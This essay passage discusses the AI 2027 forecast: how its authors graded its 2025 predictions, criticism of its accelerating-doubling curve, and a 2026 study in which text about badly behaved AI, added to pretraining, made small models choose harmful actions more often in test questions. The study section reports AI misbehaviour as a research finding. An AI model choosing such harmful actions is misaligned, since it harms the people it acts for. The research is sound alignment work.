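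In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, and progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the story's prediction was that AI would score 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored about 75. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, progress expected in the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, until the spring of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but anyone can check it because the story includes dates and figures, which few novelists provide.

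The pace later picked up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, a rate between the story's figures for early 2026 and January 2027. The two measures differ because the story counts only progress in algorithms. The match supports the early chapters but doesn't make the theft or the endings any more certain.

Critics attacked the forecast from two directions. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that it did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the calculations behind the dates. One of the curves assumed that the length of task an AI can do keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, all the doublings together take

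4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The curve reaches infinity after 40 months whatever level of ability it starts from, so today's abilities hardly affect the date. It follows the same kind of series as Yudkowsky's of 1996, but its intervals shrink more slowly. The team replaced the model at the end of 2025, which moved its dates several years later. In April 2026 the team moved them earlier as AI improved.

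A forecaster should make those revisions, but a story cannot incorporate them. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Readers like him are likely to remember the theft and the year in the title, and few will look up the revised median.

### Stories that machines read

Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text that include fiction about AI, a use Vinge did not plan for. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether what models read about AI during training affects how they behave. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut a measure of such choices from 45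 per cent to 9. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The documents were synthetic and the models small by the standards of 2026. Answering test questions is also easier than behaving well with access to real computers, so the result does not show that *The Terminator* has made any product dangerous. It does complicate forecasting, because a widely copied story about a treacherous machine may slightly change the machines that later learn from it, and so affect what forecasters are trying to predict. Developers can test for this, and they can add other kinds of stories to the training text.
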